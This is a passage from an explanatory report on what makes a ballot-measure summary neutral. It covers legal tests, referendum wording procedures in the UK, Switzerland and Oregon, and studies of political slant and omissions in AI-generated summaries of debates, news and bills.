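If the ballots are already printed, a court can order officials not to count the votes, as happened with Utah's Amendment D and, a month later, with an Arkansas initiative on medical marijuana. The Arkansas Supreme Court found that the initiative's title did not tell voters the measure would limit the legislature's power to amend an earlier marijuana measure. The most drastic remedy is to void an amendment after voters have approved it, as Florida's court did in *Armstrong*. A court that does this comes closest to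 assuming that better wording would have changed voters' minds, but the 2002 vote suggests it would not have changed the minds of most Floridians.

### Applying the tests to a machine's summary

These rules govern official texts, but anyone reviewing an AI summary can borrow the tests behind them. Several require only the summary, the measure and some knowledge of current law. The two campaigns' summaries of Measure A would fare like this:

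| Question | Where it comes from | Result for Measure A |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary cover the main outlines? | Massachusetts | The favorable version fails because it omits the senior discount |
| Does it present a change in current law as something else? | Florida | The hostile version gives the new tax rate without the old one, so readers can't see the size of the change |
| Would deleting a phrase remove any information? | Colorado | "Just" can go from "just 30 cents a day" |
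| Can a reader tell what happens after a yes and a no vote? | Oregon | Neither version explains that bus fares for seniors would stay lower if the measure failed |
| What would an ordinary reader infer from an exception? | Massachusetts | "Nothing extra on groceries or medicine" correctly implies that other goods will cost more |

The Colorado question may be the easiest to automate, because a program can delete a phrase and check whether any fact about the measure is lost. The question about current law is harder, because a model given only the text of a measure may lack information about what the law already requires. The text of the Massachusetts tax cut did not show that capital gains were affected, so a good summary of that initiative also required the existing tax code.

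California's "considerable latitude" transfers less well to AI summaries. It rests on the legislature's decision to have one official, who answers to voters, write one text by a deadline. No statute gives a chatbot the authority to decide a measure's chief purposes. A developer can also easily generate many versions of a summary and check whether a fairer one of the same length was available. Rockwell treated Bonta's first title as irrelevant, but for an AI summary, an earlier and more balanced version would be some of the best evidence of slant.

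The presumption that voters know current law is also a poor basis for judging a chatbot's answer, since people often ask what a measure would do because they don't know the law. California's 100-word limit for the title and summary together is a better excuse for an omission, but chatbots rarely face such a limit.

The ban on wording "likely to create prejudice" can in principle be applied to AI summaries, but judges usually apply it by reading the text and imagining a voter's reaction, which leaves much to their discretion. Researchers could test whether a summary's wording is likely to create prejudice with experiments like those on ballot wording.

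## What it means for a summary to be neutral

Most state laws require an impartial or fair ballot title, while AI developers describe their goals in different terms. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how language models discuss politics, reports that Anthropic aims for even-handedness and OpenAI mainly for objectivity. These goals can conflict, because a summary that treats both sides alike may understate strong evidence for one of them, while a summary that follows the evidence may look one-sided.

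### Six standards

People who call a summary neutral may have any of these standards in mind:

| Standard | A summary meets it if |
|---|---|
| Equal room | Each side gets the same amount of space |
| Proportion to the text | Each provision gets space according to its length in the measure |
| Proportion to effect | Each provision gets space according to how much it would change in practice |
| Fidelity to the evidence | Each claim is as strong as the evidence for it, even when this helps one side |
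| Acceptability | Informed supporters and informed opponents both consider it fair |
| No shift in votes | Readers vote as they would have after reading the full text |

The balanced summary of Measure A has three facts on each side, but 37 of its 53 words describe the drawbacks. That share, 70%, is closer to the hostile version's 81% than to the favorable version's 43%. The word counts are uneven because explaining the council's power over the revenue takes twelve words, while saying "for ten years" takes only three. A writer could even them out by padding the description of the grocery exemption or dropping the old tax rate, but either change would make the summary less useful.

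A program could easily divide a summary's space by the length of each provision without judging what matters, but laws are often long where the definitions are complicated. Suppose Measure A is 2,000 words long, with half of them defining the exempt groceries and medicines, and a 40-word clause repeals the senior discount. A 50-word summary would have 25 words on the exemption and one on the discount. Sponsors could also exploit this standard by describing the benefits at length.

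Practical effect is closer to what voters care about, but there are several ways to measure it. Nearly every household would pay the higher sales tax, which costs about $110 a year at the median. Suppose that 9,000 older riders would also lose a discount worth $300 a year each. The tax affects more people, but each of those riders would lose more from the discount than the median household would pay in tax. Measuring practical effect also requires predicting how many people would use the night buses, and the two campaigns will probably disagree about that.

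Fidelity to the evidence matters mainly for predictions. The six facts about Measure A are not in dispute, but a voter may also want to know whether night buses reduce drunk driving. If good studies show that they do, a summary that covers the question should say so, even though this helps the measure's supporters. Giving both sides equal room would require adding a matching drawback, even without equally good evidence for one.

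Informed people on both sides would probably accept a good summary, but they might also accept a useless one, such as "Measure A changes bus service, fares and taxes." Campaigns also have a reason to object to a fair summary if complaining might get them a more favorable one.

Comparing votes is the most direct way to measure a summary's influence, but errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose 30 of 100 older voters and 66 of 100 younger voters support Measure A after reading the full text. A summary that omits the senior discount and the grocery exemption might raise support to 48 among older voters and lower it to 48 among younger voters. The total is 96 out of 200 either way, even though the summary misled both groups. The full text is also a poor benchmark when people don't understand it. In the Pennsylvania experiment, a little background information changed many votes on the official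 wording.

The standards conflict most clearly over the senior discount. It would get about a sixth of the summary if space were divided equally, but one word if space were proportional to the text. Its cost to each older rider could justify putting it first. If few voters use the discount, leaving it out might not measurably change the vote.

Practical effect seems to be the best guide for choosing facts, because people read a summary to learn what a measure would do. The evidence should determine how firmly the writer states a prediction. The other standards work better as checks on a finished draft. If one side gets 70% of the words, or only one side objects, the writer should be able to explain why.

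### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Some people doubt that any summary can be neutral. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Every summary includes some facts and leaves out others.
2. Choosing the facts requires a judgment about what matters, which reflects someone's values.
3. A text that reflects someone's values is not neutral.
4. Therefore, no summary is neutral.

Premise 1 is true of anything shorter than the measure. Premise 2 also seems right, because even if a writer follows a mechanical rule, such as including every provision that costs a household more than $50 a year, someone has to choose the rule.

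Premise 3, which people often leave unstated, is the weakest. The $50 rule reflects the view that household costs matter, but both supporters and opponents of Measure A probably hold that view, so a choice can depend on values without depending on the ones in dispute. The argument shows that no summary is free of values, but not that every summary favors a side.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give further reasons for the same conclusion. They define political neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are also a political position. They also argue that staying silent tends to favor whichever side is already stronger, and that neutrality itself promotes certain values, such as tolerance. In their view, nobody can fully verify neutrality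 either, because a text's consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden.

The point about moderates is stronger for opinions than for descriptions, because a summary that mentions both the buses and the tax isn't recommending a compromise between them. The point about silence applies directly to summaries, because leaving out the senior discount helps the supporters even if the writer didn't mean to take a side.

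Fisher and colleagues also see technical obstacles to neutrality. The people who select a model's training data and rate its answers can pass on their biases. A model's answers also vary at random, so it could be neutral on average and still slanted in a particular conversation. If half of a city's voters read the favorable summary of Measure A and half read the hostile one, the slants might cancel out in the total vote, but no voter would have read a neutral summary.

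### Ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues do not conclude that developers should stop trying. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four concern a single answer, three concern a whole AI system, and one concerns all the systems that people can choose from. For Measure A, they might work like this:

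| Technique | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to discuss the measure | The voter learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It explains how sales taxes work instead | The answer may confuse or frustrate the voter |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views of the measure | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels its summary as slanted | The summary can still influence the voter |
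| Uniform neutrality | It gives every voter much the same answer | Everyone gets the same slant, if there is one |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each voter's own politics | Voters see less of the other side |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | Knowing about a bias may not prevent its effect |
| Neutrality through diversity | Voters compare tools with different leanings | The tools may contradict one another |

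Reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality are the most useful of these for a ballot summary. Refusal is safe for the developer, but it sends voters to sources that may be worse. Reflective neutrality is hardly neutral here, because two neighbors could ask the same question and one could get the favorable summary of Measure A while the other gets the hostile one.

An answer can present several views and still be unfair if it gives one side its best argument and the other its worst. Fisher and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that 99.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about political opinions fit reasonable pluralism. GPT-4o also labeled the answers, and two people who checked a small sample of the labels reached 75% agreement. The result is weak evidence of balance because it doesn't rule out this kind of uneven treatment.

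### Comparing summaries without a zero point

Another reply to the impossibility argument is that people can compare degrees of slant without knowing what perfect neutrality would look like. Scientists compared temperatures long before they knew where absolute zero was. Similarly, deleting "just" from the favorable summary of Measure A makes it less slanted, and replacing "some flexibility over spending" with the 20% figure reduces the slant further.

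Comparing summaries works best when one is better in some respect and no worse in any other. If two drafts are equally long and clear, but one includes a material fact that the other omits, there is little reason to prefer the one that omits it. Comparison is harder when each draft has an advantage. One might start with the buses and explain the tax well, while another starts with the tax and explains the buses better.

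Summaries that slant in opposite directions are harder to compare. Most people would agree on which summary of Measure A is more favorable, but to decide which is further from neutral, they need some idea of where neutral lies, and the six standards give different answers. A developer can usually make progress without settling this. If informed opponents consider one draft too favorable and informed supporters consider another too hostile, the developer can look for a draft between them that draws fewer serious objections from both groups.

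### False balance

Treating two views equally can create the kind of false impression that a neutral summary should prevent. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", in which a writer presents a less credible view as equally valid. Suppose eight of nine good studies find that night buses reduce drunk driving and one finds no effect. It would be true to write "studies disagree", but many readers would imagine something closer to an even split.

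A neutral summary should describe the weight of the evidence. "Eight of nine studies found a reduction" takes only a few more words than "studies disagree". But readers may still misjudge the evidence if the summary gives both sides equal space. In a 2016 paper, the psychologist Derek Koehler reported that people who read one expert comment from each side perceived less agreement among experts, even though they had also seen the actual numbers. It is therefore safer to give the numbers and leave out the paired quotations.

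Another answer is to limit balance to questions that evidence can't settle. Whether the buses reduce drunk driving is a factual question, but whether they are worth $110 a year to a household that never uses them depends on what people value. A summary can follow the evidence on the first question and present both answers to the second. Many disputes about ballot measures are about values, so false balance may be a smaller problem for them than for topics like climate science.

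Someone still has to decide which facts are settled, and politics can influence that decision. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites research in which training models for truthfulness gave them a left-leaning bias, and suggests that removing bias could make models less truthful. Other possible explanations are that the examples of truthfulness were slanted, or that the researchers' test of political bias counted some accurate statements as left-leaning. A developer who simply trained the model back toward the center would not find out which explanation was right, and might make it less accurate.

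Writers can reduce the risk by stating where a factual claim comes from and how certain it is. They should also hold claims from both sides to the same standard of evidence. If they include a supporter's forecast based on one consultant's report, they shouldn't require several published studies before including an opponent's.

### Testing questions on voters

Because people disagree about the right standard, some governments rely on a procedure instead. Under the UK's *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*, the Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, must publish its views on whether voters can understand a proposed referendum question. It can recommend new wording, but Parliament decides whether to use it.

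Under the Electoral Commission's guidelines, listed in *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010), a referendum question should be clear and should not mislead voters or encourage them to consider one answer more favorably than the other. The Commission asks campaigners and plain-language experts for comments and hires researchers to test the question on ordinary voters. In Wales, participants answered the question as if they were voting and marked any words they found difficult. They then explained what they thought the question meant and what would change if the proposal passed.

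The Welsh proposal would have let the National Assembly make laws on all matters in 20 subject areas without first asking the UK Parliament for permission. An explanation above the question repeatedly used "devolved areas", which some participants in a test of the question took to mean deprived or developing parts of Wales. Others thought the vote was about independence or new taxes, and nothing in the explanation corrected them. A few of these people voted no in the test but said they would have voted yes if they had understood the question.

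The Commission's proposed rewrite said that the Assembly could not make laws on defense, tax or welfare benefits, whatever the result. AI summaries may also need to include what a measure does not do, which a model that only condenses the text is likely to omit. For example, a voter who thinks Measure A would raise bus fares for everyone may need to read that it affects only the senior discount.

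Most participants in Wales could vote as they intended, although many misunderstood what the referendum was about. A test of votes alone would have missed much of the problem. The Commission didn't have time to test its rewrite, and it had no power to suggest changes to the substance of the question.

### Scotland in 2014 and the EU in 2016

Before Scotland's independence referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes how the polling company tested it in late 2012 through interviews with 203 people and ten focus groups with another 62. Participants found the question easy to understand, but people on both sides of the debate thought "Do you agree" encouraged a yes vote. Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which became the question on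 the ballot.

Wording could matter more than the participants thought. They didn't expect the original phrase to affect the result much, but UK Parliament's *Current separation referendum question "biased" says Scottish Affairs Committee* reports a poll of 3,900 Scottish adults in which 41% said yes when the question began "Do you agree" and 39% when it began "Do you agree or disagree". Only 33% said yes when the question asked whether Scotland should become independent or remain part of the UK.

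If each wording went to about a third of the sample, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the eight-point difference probably was not. The last version both dropped "agree" and named the alternative, so the poll cannot show which change mattered more. It also cannot show which question was neutral. The question voters saw in 2014 dropped "agree" but still named only one option.

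Testing a question's wording also cannot settle what the proposal would involve. The University of Edinburgh's *A Question of Fairness?* welcomed the new wording but argued that even the Electoral Commission could not make the question unambiguous, because the question left open what independence would involve. Participants knew that independence meant leaving the UK but still had many questions about the practical details. A summary that filled in those details would have had to choose between the campaigns' predictions.

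The UK's EU referendum question changed twice. In 2013 the Electoral Commission warned that an early version could leave voters unsure whether the UK was already a member. It offered Parliament two replacements, according to LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament*. The government's 2015 bill used the one with yes-or-no answers: "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?"

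Researchers then tested that version in five focus groups and 89 interviews. WiredGov's *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question* (2015) explains that people understood it, but some thought it favored staying because it mentioned only that option and made it the "yes" answer. The Commission didn't consider the question significantly leading. It was mainly concerned that people who wanted to leave might not accept the result, particularly if they lost. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with answers that described each choice. The government accepted the change, and voters chose to leave in June 2016.

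Even this careful process may have missed something. Renwick and Hazell argued in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* that the new question looked balanced to someone in a polling booth but could affect the campaign. "Leave" worked well as a slogan, and two groups had already put it in their names, while the main group on the other side had called itself Britain Stronger in Europe. Only six of the 264 national referendums in democracies since 1990 had used answers other than yes and no.

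Renwick and Hazell also found that the comments to the Commission were lopsided. The UK Independence Party, which wanted to leave, made a submission, and many members of the public sent in similar ones. Labour, which wanted to stay, made none. This is a weakness of the acceptability standard, because the side that complains more can seem to have the better complaint. AI developers who rely on users to report slanted answers would have the same problem.

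User testing is the easiest of these procedures to copy. A developer could show a summary to a hundred people, ask them what the measure does, and compare their answers with the text. Asking only whether the summary seems biased would be less useful, because omissions are hard to notice. A developer couldn't test every chatbot answer this way, but could test answers on a sample of measures before each election.

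### The European code and the Swiss booklet

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends in the *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) that an impartial body check the question before the vote and give voters balanced information. The information can be an explanatory report that presents both viewpoints, or material from the two campaigns. Voters should receive it at least two weeks before the vote.

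The code combines several of the six standards. It requires a strict balance between supporters and opponents in broadcast debates, but calls perfect balance in all cases "unrealistic". It allows news programs to consider how many parties support each option. This protects against false balance when almost everyone agrees, but popularity is a poor substitute for evidence. A summary that weighted positions closely by popularity would mostly repeat the majority's view.

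One of its rules is that a ballot question should not mention the presumed consequences of approving or rejecting a proposal, but that voters should know the legal effects of their vote. An AI summary could easily apply this rule by separating provisions from predictions. It would put "Measure A funds night buses on 12 routes" in the description and "Measure A will help businesses downtown" under the supporters' arguments.

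The code doesn't explain how to tell whether a report is balanced. An earlier Council of Europe paper (2018) noted that the previous code had nothing on misleading campaign messages. The paper advised against banning false claims and recommended independent fact-checking, but fact-checking does little against selective emphasis.

Switzerland sends every voter a booklet before national votes. The *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* requires the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, to write a short, objective explanation that takes account of significant minority opinions. The Council must consider the arguments of the committee behind an initiative, but it can change or reject defamatory or blatantly false statements. The Act also requires the government's information to be complete, objective, transparent and proportionate.

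These rules don't require the author to be neutral. The government can recommend a vote as long as it doesn't contradict parliament's position. Readers at least know who wrote the text and that the author may have a preference, but they often know less about a chatbot.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's voter booklet, *Volksabstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026), gives each of two initiatives a two-page overview, then six pages of detail, four pages of arguments and the full text. A voter can stop after the overview or read on to check it. AI tools could easily copy this format by generating a short answer with links to a longer explanation, both sides' arguments and the relevant clauses. The overview still needs care, because many people will probably read nothing else.

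Official explanations can also contain plain errors. In 2016, Swiss voters rejected equal tax treatment for married couples by 50.8% to 49.2%. The government had told them the existing system disadvantaged about 80,000 working couples, but the correct figure was close to half a million (Euronews, 2019). Switzerland's highest court annulled the result in 2019, the first time it had done so for a national vote. According to Swissinfo, the judges concluded that the "incomplete and intransparent information" could have changed the outcome.

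That remedy came three years late for an error that could be expressed as a number, and slanted emphasis would be harder to challenge. Omnilex's *Inadmissibility of challenge to federal voting explanations* describes a ruling that voters cannot contest the government's explanations directly in the Federal Supreme Court. After errors in several explanations, a parliamentary committee asked for a review in 2018, and the Chancellery introduced new quality checks. An AI developer could use similar checks on figures, but would need a different test for omissions.

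### Letting both sides write

Printing arguments from both sides, as California's voter guide does, is a good way to catch omissions. If the official summary of Measure A left out the senior discount, the opponents would almost certainly mention it. They would also know which facts mattered most to their own voters, while an impartial writer might not.

The arguments are less reliable as a source of facts, since California officials don't check them. Equal space gives a weak argument the same prominence as a strong one. The arrangement also depends on each side having someone willing and able to write one. In Oregon, people can buy space for an argument, so a well-funded campaign can fill many more pages than its opponents.

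A chatbot would do better to take each side's main arguments from the campaigns' published statements, attribute them clearly, and check any facts. Writing both cases itself would lose much of the benefit, because the same model would choose both sets of arguments. If it overlooked the senior discount in the summary, it might overlook it again in the case against. When a small local measure has no organized opposition, the chatbot should tell the user so and point out the costs in the measure's text.

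### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Oregon has also asked ordinary voters to write part of its voters' pamphlet. For the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began officially in 2010, organizers selected about two dozen voters at random, adjusting the selection so the group resembled the state's population. The panel spent several days questioning both campaigns and independent experts about one measure. It then wrote a one-page statement for the pamphlet with its main findings and the best reasons to vote each way.

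This process addresses several weaknesses of the others. The panelists have no official position to defend, unlike the Swiss government. They have time to learn about the measure, unlike most participants in the UK tests, and they can reject a campaign's claim after hearing the reply. Their statement also comes close to meeting the acceptability standard, because people who disagree about the measure have to agree on much of the text.

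A summary can also change minds. In 2010, 21 of 24 panelists opposed Measure 73, which increased sentences for some repeat offenders, but about 57% of Oregon's voters approved it. In surveys, the political communication researcher John Gastil and colleagues found that people who read the panel's statement became less supportive of the measure. The shift could look like slant under the no-shift standard, but the statement may have helped people understand costs and legal effects they would have missed in the full text, in which case the shift was an improvement.

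A random sample of 24 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so another panel might have been less hostile to Measure 73. The organizers' choice of experts could affect what the panelists learned. The process is also slow and expensive, and Oregon's panels reviewed only one or two measures per election.

A company couldn't convene a panel for every question about every local tax, but it could pay panels to write reference summaries of perhaps 20 measures on different subjects, some sponsored by conservatives and some by liberals. Developers could then check which of the panels' main findings their models left out, and whether the omissions usually helped the same side.

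## Slant in AI summaries that nobody asked for

No published study appears to have compared AI summaries of ballot measures with reference summaries written by ordinary voters. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers asked models to summarize parliamentary debates, news articles and bills without hinting at which side to favor.

### Where the slant comes from

Models tend to use the beginning and end of a long text more than the middle, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle". *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) cites evidence of it from several kinds of documents. The weakness isn't political in itself, but it favors one side if the other side's facts tend to be in the middle. For example, an initiative often opens with its sponsors' statement of purpose, while a clause that repeals something may be in the middle.

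Training is another possible cause. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites research in which models had roughly centrist opinions after learning to predict text, then moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. A model with left-leaning opinions won't necessarily write left-leaning summaries, but it might treat the facts that matter most to the left as the most important.

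Some models also tend to interpret events instead of just reporting them. In one example from *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), the BBC's summary of an article reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary of the same article described "a growing scandal" over meat products but didn't name the animals or mention the study. The word "scandal" may be fair, but readers get that judgment before they know what happened.

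Models are also trained on much less text in languages such as Maltese and Estonian than in English, so they may lose more of what speakers of those languages say.

Finally, a model may not know the background to a law. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the likely official reasons for each. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put European Union directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for more unusual ones. The paper concludes that missing context is a greater risk to legislators than a stable ideological lean. But a model is more likely to invent reasons when asked to guess a bill's purpose than when asked to summarize the bill, and 15 bills are too few to rule out a political pattern.

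### Speakers who disappear from a debate

Cunningham and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whose views a summary leaves out. They used 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006, when the Parliament published official English translations. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two small models that anyone can download, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3. Each model summarized every debate by four methods, using each method once on the English translation and once on the original languages, producing 2,000 summaries in total.

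Standard ways of scoring summaries would have missed the problem. One, BERTScore, compares the meanings of the words in two texts and gives a score, usually between 0 and 1. To show its weakness, Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries. They scored four summaries, first by comparing each with the whole debate and then speaker by speaker.

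| Summary | Score for the whole debate | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Swaps John's and Paul's positions | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Omits Ringo | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The whole-debate score rates a fair paraphrase lower than a summary that reverses two people's views. The per-speaker score rates the paraphrase higher, but only slightly, so it is more useful for comparing groups of speakers than for judging a single summary.

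To calculate scores by speaker for the real debates, Cunningham and colleagues tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone:

1. A separate model, Alibaba's Qwen3, read the summary and wrote down everything it attributed to a particular speaker, sorted into issues, positions, arguments and proposals.
2. BERTScore compared this reconstruction with the original speech.
3. If the summary had skipped the speaker, there was nothing to reconstruct and the score was close to zero.

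The comparison measures recall, which is how much of the speech appears in the summary, and precision, which is how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker was in the speech. Low recall for one group is a sign of inclusion bias, the systematic omission of some groups' content. Low precision means the summary misrepresents the group.

The method depends on Qwen3 reading the summaries correctly, and it seems to have done so. Three experts checked its reconstructions for 30 speakers and rated them 96% accurate. When three other models repeated the reconstruction of 147 speeches, the scores agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.74 between any two models.

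### Speaking order, language and party

Speaking order had the largest effect. The table shows the scores that the researchers' regression predicts for the first, middle and last speakers, calculated from its published coefficients.

| Model | Summary written in one step (first / middle / last) | Summary written in stages (first / middle / last) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
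| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 summarized a debate in one step, a speaker in the middle scored less than half as much as the first speaker. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored the last speakers and left out many of the middle ones.

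Cunningham and colleagues tried to correct the speaking-order pattern by telling the models to give all speakers equal attention, but the instruction made no significant difference in any of the five. It also made GPT-5's summaries less faithful overall, reducing the predicted score for a middle speaker from 0.42 to 0.28. This may be because mentioning everyone left less room for what each person had argued.

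Summarizing in stages worked better. The model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then wrote one summary for each heading, covering all the speeches, and combined these into a final text. For every model, this reduced the differences in how well early, middle and late speakers were represented. But with the two Claude models, much of the reduction came from representing the first speaker less well. A shorter version that skipped the summaries for each heading was unreliable. With Phi-4, it left middle speakers at 0.08 and raised the last speakers from 0.19 to 0.55.

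Earlier research found that stages helped with scientific papers but made summaries of other kinds of text worse. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the stages need to follow the structure of the material instead of dividing it into arbitrary chunks. For a ballot measure, the headings could be what the measure provides, who pays, what it repeals and when it ends. A model that had to fill in "what it repeals" for every section of Measure A would be more likely to find the senior discount.

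Speakers of less common languages also scored lower, and summarizing in stages generally didn't fix this. The gap remained even when the models worked from the official English translations. The Parliament often translated a speech into a more common language first and then into English, so some of the content may have been lost before any model read it. The software that compared texts across languages was also less reliable for the rarer ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the summaries.

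After adjusting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models represented speakers from left-of-center parties more completely than others. Phi-4 did the same, but only when it summarized in stages, because its one-step summaries left out too many people for a difference between parties to be visible. The gap was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries omitted more of what speakers outside the left said, rather than attributing false statements to them.

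The regression does not establish that these models prefer left-wing arguments, because it adjusts for when people spoke but not for how long they spoke or how concrete their proposals were. If left-of-center members gave speeches that were easier to condense, a model with no political lean could produce the same gap. Cunningham and colleagues also show the party differences in charts without listing the numbers, which makes it hard to compare their size with the effect of speaking order.

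### How often news summaries interpret the news

Pastorino and Moosavi asked more broadly how often a news summary adds an interpretation at all. Their benchmark, a standard set of examples for comparing models, contains 15,499 summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the article through a particular interpretation, for example by stressing some facts, assigning blame or using evaluative words.

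Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and the majority decided. An expert in linguistics then labeled 320 of the summaries independently, consulting a second expert in uncertain cases. The expert labels agreed with 77.8% of the models' "framed" verdicts, but also counted 16.3% of the summaries that the models had called "not framed" as framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct their results:

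framing rate = 0.778 × share labeled framed + 0.163 × share labeled not framed

If the models labeled 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate would be 0.778 × 60% + 0.163 × 40%, or about 53%. The rate for the BBC's own summaries of political news was roughly the same, and nearly all the more capable AI systems exceeded it. For health and science, the human rate was only 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too.

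The correction may make the systems look more alike than they are, because a system's corrected rate can't fall below 16% and would be only 78% if the models labeled all its summaries as framed. The experts checked only AI-written summaries, so nobody knows whether the correction is right for human-written ones.

Length may explain part of the difference between people and models. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, while the BBC's summaries are single sentences. A longer summary has more room for interpretation, though the overall link between length and framing was weak.

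Systems trained further on the BBC's own summaries had framing rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without that training. This suggests that framing is partly learned, and that developers could reduce it by training models on plain summaries.

For ballot measures, the benchmark has two serious limits. It records whether a summary is framed but not in which direction, so the favorable and hostile versions of Measure A would count the same. A system that favored one party every time could get the same score as one that favored each party half the time. Most of the systems tested are also old. They include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and some date from before chatbots became popular, so Pastorino and Moosavi's rates are weak evidence about today's tools.

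### Tools that tone down the news

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features built into Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet. In February and March 2026, they had each browser summarize 13,777 political news articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning U.S. outlets. They added no instructions of their own, so the 41,331 summaries are close to what ordinary users would see.

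In an average summary, the article supported about 83% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The rest contained something the article didn't confirm, often accurate background that the browser had added.

An LLM judge, a model that scores another model's text, then rated the political slant of every article and summary. The summaries were usually no more slanted than the articles, and often less so. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a more neutral summary, while about 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

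The results were less consistent when the judge rated how favorable each text was to a party. The table shows how often each browser produced a more neutral summary of a partisan article.

| Article's stance | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors Democrats | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Opposes Democrats | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Favors Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Opposes Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |

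On average, the browsers toned down 41.2% of articles that favored Republicans but only 22.6% of those that opposed them. The gap looks like a slant against Republicans, but Xia and colleagues caution that the articles may have expressed support and opposition differently. For example, a summary can easily drop a columnist's praise for a Republican senator, but a report that a court ruled against the senator will sound negative in almost any wording.

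The direction of the effect also depends on whether one compares rates or totals. The browsers were more likely to tone down an article if it favored Republicans, but the sample had about five times as many articles opposing Republicans as favoring them. In total, the browsers toned down roughly 950 articles that opposed Republicans and 340 that favored them, so someone who read all the summaries would have seen less hostility to Republicans than someone who read all the articles. Rates are better for judging whether the tools treat similar articles alike, and totals are better for estimating the tools' effect on what people read.

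These ratings contain errors. In a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, human reviewers agreed with the judge on 82% of its ratings of stance toward Republicans. If the judge made more mistakes on one kind of article, those mistakes could account for some of the gap.

A calmer summary isn't always fairer. Xia and colleagues measured tone and stance but did not check which facts the browsers left out. If a newspaper article made a well-supported argument that Measure A's revenue estimate is too high, a summary could lose the article's critical tone by dropping the evidence, and it would score as an improvement on their test.

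### Toward the center or away from it

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) also found that models tend to move toward the center, both in their summaries and in their ratings of news articles. Of the nine models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 wrote by far the most ideological summaries.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 downloadable models write one summary for each group of articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The summaries contained too little centrist content and too much partisan content.

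The results may be compatible because the tasks differ. A model that summarizes one partisan article can make it more neutral by softening its language. A model that combines several articles has to select material from them, and a partisan article may contain more distinctive claims than a centrist one. The studies also measured slant differently. Huang and colleagues used a classifier to label each sentence of a summary as left, center or right, but a single sentence often has too little context for a reliable label. A chatbot that searches the web to answer a question about a ballot measure is doing something closer to combining articles, so the drift toward the center in single-article summaries may not protect its users from slant.

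Huang and colleagues also found that medium-sized models were often fairer than larger ones. Telling models to be fair helped only some of them, and no method the researchers tried reliably made summaries match the sources' attitudes toward the people and organizations mentioned. The order of the sources had no significant effect, unlike in the European Parliament study, possibly because each group of articles had fewer than 5,000 words. If so, the lost-in-the-middle problem is less of a risk for a short city measure than for a long state initiative.

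### Opinions and real measures

Many studies of political bias in AI ask models for their opinions, usually with multiple-choice questions. Opinions are much easier to test than summaries, but they may not predict how a model summarizes a real ballot measure.

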